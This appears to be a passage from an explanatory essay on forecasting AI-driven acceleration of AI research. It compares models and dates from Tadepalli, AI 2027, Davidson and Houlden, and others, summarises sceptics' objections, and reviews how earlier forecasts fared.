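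These definitions differ from everyday use. Tadepalli counts it as efficiency if an agent starts writing better code at the same cost, and as capability if it starts doing a task that previously only people could do.

Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only people can do eventually hold everything up. With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company could do would be

maximum research = human researchers / (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

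σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, a company whose AI can do half of the tasks can do at most 5.9 times as much research as its people could alone. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

Improving capability alone can't keep progress accelerating either, but for a different reason. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and its chips can supply AI labour equal to 3,000 researchers. Teaching the AI new tasks makes its labour more useful but doesn't add to it, so the company's research can never exceed what 4,000 researchers would do. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. It can keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and in the long run the rate of progress depends on whichever improves more slowly.

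Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and both have to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. AI has been getting about 2.5 times more efficient every year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. The capability return is 3.45. On these figures acceleration would sustain itself, but a 6 percent fall in the efficiency return would end it.

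The capability return comes from METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in its tests. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the figure to about 30 percent. Even then, the capability return would be about 1.4, so efficiency would remain the tighter constraint.

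The efficiency estimate matters more but is no more reliable. Tadepalli averages growth rates from four sources, giving half the weight to falling prices for models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The lowest rate, from a source that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, is less than a tenth of the highest. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency return fell short. He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too noisy and may not describe current AI development.

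Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. If we count it as a research input, using a figure he takes from Ho and Whitfill, inputs grow faster and the efficiency return falls to about 0.8. He also leaves out full automation and any special effect of superhuman research taste, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

Cheaper agents are useful only if the company has more good work for them, a concern that also underlies Trammell's limit on parallel research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to make NanoGPT train faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agents' results come from a single run, so the level at which they stopped is uncertain. If other research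 works this way, making agents ten times cheaper would mostly let a company reach the same plateau for less money.

### Fast progress in AI research alone

A company could pass all these thresholds and still see little acceleration elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy, and only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback loop. Better algorithms might keep improving an agent's ability to optimise code while adding less and less to its ability to run a hospital ward, perhaps because nobody has suitable data on that work.

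Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other work with quick, reliable checks, such as mathematics and much of programming. METR's estimate comes mostly from benchmarks of such work, so the doubling could partly reflect narrow gains. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption could also explain that result, so it doesn't show on its own what the models can do.

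Narrow progress might also become broad quite suddenly. An AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while they work, and this method would help with jobs that have little training data. Nobody knows whether optimising for benchmarks is likely to lead to such a discovery.

Even if AI speeds up only some kinds of projects, each new team of AI research agents could be quicker to build than the last, but the bank's project would still have to wait for its customers.

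## How forecasters turn these arguments into dates

To put a date on a milestone, a forecaster has to estimate how far away it is and how fast progress will be. Forecasters often measure the distance in years of progress at the old pace, before AI did much of the research. Suppose a milestone is four of those years away. If AI has doubled the pace and it stays at that level, the wait is two years. If the pace instead keeps doubling every six months, the wait is a little under one year. Two people who agree about what AI can do today can therefore give different dates because they expect the pace to change differently.

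### Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that automated researchers would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. His argument, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, starts from the premise that a company could make huge numbers of copies of an AI system as good as an expert AI researcher. He considered several obstacles, including limited computing power for experiments and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and judged that none would definitively slow progress.

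The forecast depends on that judgement. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the exponent q is −0.4, a company with a fixed stock of chips can progress at most 5.7 times as fast, so the decade of progress would take at least 21 months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, gave more detailed dates. One contributor wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that, in the scenario, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

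Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the team relied on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance. AI assistance then shortens that time. If a step would take people ten years on their own and AI makes research 25 times faster, the step takes less than five months.

An early milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The team expected it to make AI progress five times faster. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, the multiplier reaches about 2,500 by the time of superintelligence. This multiplier compares progress with what people could achieve without AI at that stage, when the easy ideas are gone, so it doesn't measure the speedup over the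 recent pace. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the scenario fits ten years of progress at recent rates into 13 months, about nine times the recent pace.

The scenario's timeline was also somewhat faster than the team's best guess by the time it was published. Their model gave a significant chance that superintelligence would not arrive before 2100.

### A speedup without a date

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that the company's computing power stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety. They don't predict when AI will take over AI research.

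They use three uncertain inputs. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The return to research, r, lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches a limit. Each doubling of software then takes a different time from the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

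Here p is lower when extra researchers get in each other's way. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes 6 percent less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and 9 percent more when r is 0.8. The simulation lowers r as software approaches its limit.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress will happen in one year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth will. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. Their simulation holds computing power fixed, so three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

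Their range for the initial speedup is almost enough to produce these results. If software progress stayed at its initial speed for a year, three years of overall progress would require a sixfold speedup and ten years a twentyfold one. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, which gives a 60 percent chance of at least 6 and a 17 percent chance of at least 20. Over one year, the runs that accelerate seem to roughly balance those that slow down or reach the limit.

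The estimate of the initial speedup comes from surveys of AI researchers, guesses about particular improvements and a Cobb-Douglas model, which sets no limit on what extra labour can achieve. Davidson and Houlden call their analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They trust the broad finding that progress could easily be more than three times faster over a year, but not 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works.

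### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra published her revised forecast a day later. She bases it on this doubling and on the labour uplift of about 10 that she infers from it. If the acceleration compounds, continuing the trend leads to superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027.

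The evidence that it compounds is mixed. Cotra herself calls the extrapolation "naive" and says the uplift could be substantially higher or lower than 10.

The *AI 2027* team responded with a larger set of calculations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on its AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

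They estimate from METR's report that AI is making overall progress about 1.7 times faster. Their main methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
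| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Most of them use figures from Anthropic, so if its benchmark scores or its staff's estimates are misleading, several dates will be wrong in the same direction.

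The February date is the least convincing. The team used a model to simulate AI progress thousands of times under different assumptions, then kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large. The runs it kept are therefore unusual results from a model that had just made a bad prediction, and their assumptions may fit the present for the wrong reasons. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

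The published probabilities also include a good deal of personal judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had already explained that the team based its overall views only partly on its models. That seems reasonable, since no model includes everything a forecaster knows, but it makes it harder to tell why one member says 35 percent and another says 65.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did, but he is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks the report shows that better models add more research labour than he had thought, but provides only slight evidence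 that extra labour can overcome a shortage of computing power. He writes that it "could still go either way".

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years above 50 percent, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10 to 20 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can get many factors of ten more out of a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even his more sceptical forecast includes rapid progress, since he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027.

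Dates from AI companies need more care because some of them are plans. Toner and colleagues report that OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI didn't say how likely it was to meet that date, and a company can set an ambitious goal to focus its staff or attract investors. Its September 2026 announcement that it had an automated research intern suggests that it takes the plan seriously, but an intern that works under human direction is still far from a researcher that works on its own.

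Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" will exist by early 2027, which is only a few months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, says a more precise one would have been better, and explains why this one will probably be wrong.

### What the sceptics dispute

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, identified the assumptions behind *AI 2027*. The scenario requires AI to speed up its own development enormously, become good at a wide range of work, and learn almost all of that work inside the laboratory. It also requires developers to build the superhuman coder without much help from AI, since that help is supposed to come from the coder itself.

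Newman shows how a 2,500-fold speedup could arise. AI might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each one, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Multiplying 10 × 5 × 2 × 25 gives 2,500. Any one of these improvements would be a remarkable achievement. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated a factor of about 2.3 for Claude's choice of experiments, far below Newman's 10.

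His objection about the laboratory is close to Reed's argument that AI can't practise most skills in a data centre. Newman's example is Waymo, which rented a car park beside two blocks of flats in San Francisco for its self-driving cars. When many of the cars gathered there at night, they honked at each other incessantly, which apparently nobody on the development team had anticipated. A superintelligent designer might foresee more such problems, but *AI 2027* leaves almost no time to discover the ones the designer misses.

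Newman also doubted that AI tools would soon provide a large enough initial speedup to start the process, because engineers spend much of their time on things other than coding. This objection has since weakened. METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup suggests that AI can speed up progress considerably while people still direct the research, although it is well short of the fivefold speedup expected from a superhuman coder.

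In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to how the *AI 2027* team used METR's finding, which concerns the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take longer accept that this automation may come soon. They doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts in every field, because developers may need slow, expensive data from those fields. METR's report has no evidence about that step, so it shouldn't change their minds about it.

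He also thinks the high estimates of labour uplift have absurd consequences. On his assumptions, making each researcher 7 times faster is worth about as much as having 7², or 49, times as many researchers. If AI made researchers that much faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of them than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own staff about a similar trade-off, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

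This is a useful check on the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, because people may answer more carefully when they have to name something they would give up. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding assistant, so the answers measure only the further gain from newer models. OpenAI's staff may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3.

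He also cites Google DeepMind's return to near the top of public benchmarks in late 2026 as evidence that AI assistance isn't yet decisive. If better internal models were the main source of progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. Google may have caught up through better ideas or more chips, but that would still support his point. The comparison is less informative about the strongest models, which companies don't release.

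The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention doesn't make the later stages equally fast. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider effects of AI to take decades too.

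Their argument applies better to the bank than to an AI company that builds agents for its own researchers. In a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if he saw evidence that AI companies were rapidly giving their systems the authority of team leaders, including control over purchases and large sums of money. The evidence published so far mostly describes people directing agents.

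### Why the same evidence leads to different dates

A July 2025 workshop brought together people who disagree on many of these points. Toner and colleagues, who describe the workshop, warn that new data may not settle the matter, because those who expect rapid automation and those who expect progress to level off make different assumptions about how AI research works.

The reaction to METR's report shows how people can accept the same figures and expect different dates. Those who think of AI research as a series of tasks see agents completing more of them each month and expect the rest to follow, while those who think progress depends on a few difficult tasks, such as choosing a research direction, can still expect a long wait. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests separating claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it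 will go. METR's report is better evidence about direction than about speed, because its range for the acceleration is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3.

Interviews with researchers show a similar split. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

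Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

Where the researchers work may explain part of the split. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics said their colleagues reward criticism and remember AI's broken promises. Some also pointed out that companies need to impress investors. Each side therefore has useful experience and a reason to be biased.

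The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is a waste of time were probably less likely to take part.

### How earlier forecasts have done

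*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its team to grade it. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, the team's preliminary estimate of the pace rose to about 75 percent.

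By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI was speeding up progress at one company 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This assessment and the earlier one can both be correct, because the earlier one combined many different measures, while this one covers only AI's effect on the pace of progress at that company. The later measure is more relevant to engineering time but also much less certain.

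The team's dates have changed considerably. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August he gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and three months later he thought one would likely arrive in 2027.

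The methods also changed. The original model used METR's time horizon to predict when an automated coder would arrive, but nobody knew how long a horizon that would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles, so an uplift of 2 becomes 3, then 5, then 9. This avoids guessing the required horizon, but the forecaster still has to decide how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

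When a forecast moves by more than a year within three months, its new date probably isn't accurate to within a few months either, although it is good practice to change a forecast when new evidence arrives.

Several forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026, as shown by the *AI 2027* team's model and Greenblatt's low estimate of the speedup. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* acknowledges a similar mistake, a forecast that AI's time horizon would be about 4 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. It now looks more like 20 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

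That pattern helps explain why a milestone can arrive on time without having the expected effect. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 expected agents to go from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. One guessed that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. The leading models reached it by November 2026, but OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A forecast that autonomous AI researchers would arrive with the 40-hour horizon would have been too early.

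The record is therefore mixed. Forecasters underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, while *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly most measurable quantities would rise. The boldest predictions, about what happens once AI can do all of AI research, remain untested because no company has reached that point.

### Capabilities and finished systems

Even if the bank had an accurate date for a superhuman AI researcher, it wouldn't know when its new payment software will work. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until an AI system has some capability, until AI affects the physical world, and until people are no longer involved in AI research. None of them is the time until somebody finishes a large coordinated system and puts it into use.

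*AI 2027* comes closer than most forecasts. In its scenario for November 2027, 400,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher share a memory and work together as "a near-perfect hive mind". OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, so this would be a 40-fold increase. Second Thoughts cites a rule of thumb from Google engineer Jeff Dean that a distributed computer system generally needs a redesign whenever it grows 100-fold. By that rule, the number of agents alone might not require a redesign. But the scenario's agents have to run a whole research programme rather than work on one mathematical problem, and do so with almost none of the coordination losses that today's teams suffer.

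Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people who aren't very worried about AI often expect human-level AI to arrive early but to change the real world only much later. She suggests asking how many years of progress each calendar year would bring in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics once AI could do all their intellectual work. People who agree completely about when that AI will arrive may give answers as different as two and a hundred.

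The 12-month project includes 8 months of design, coding and debugging. Davidson and Houlden's automated researchers, which think 30 times as fast as people, would finish that work in about eight days, but the company would still need 4 months for training runs, trials and approvals. To predict when the system will be finished, a forecaster would have to estimate how quickly those steps will get shorter. Most published forecasts don't attempt this.
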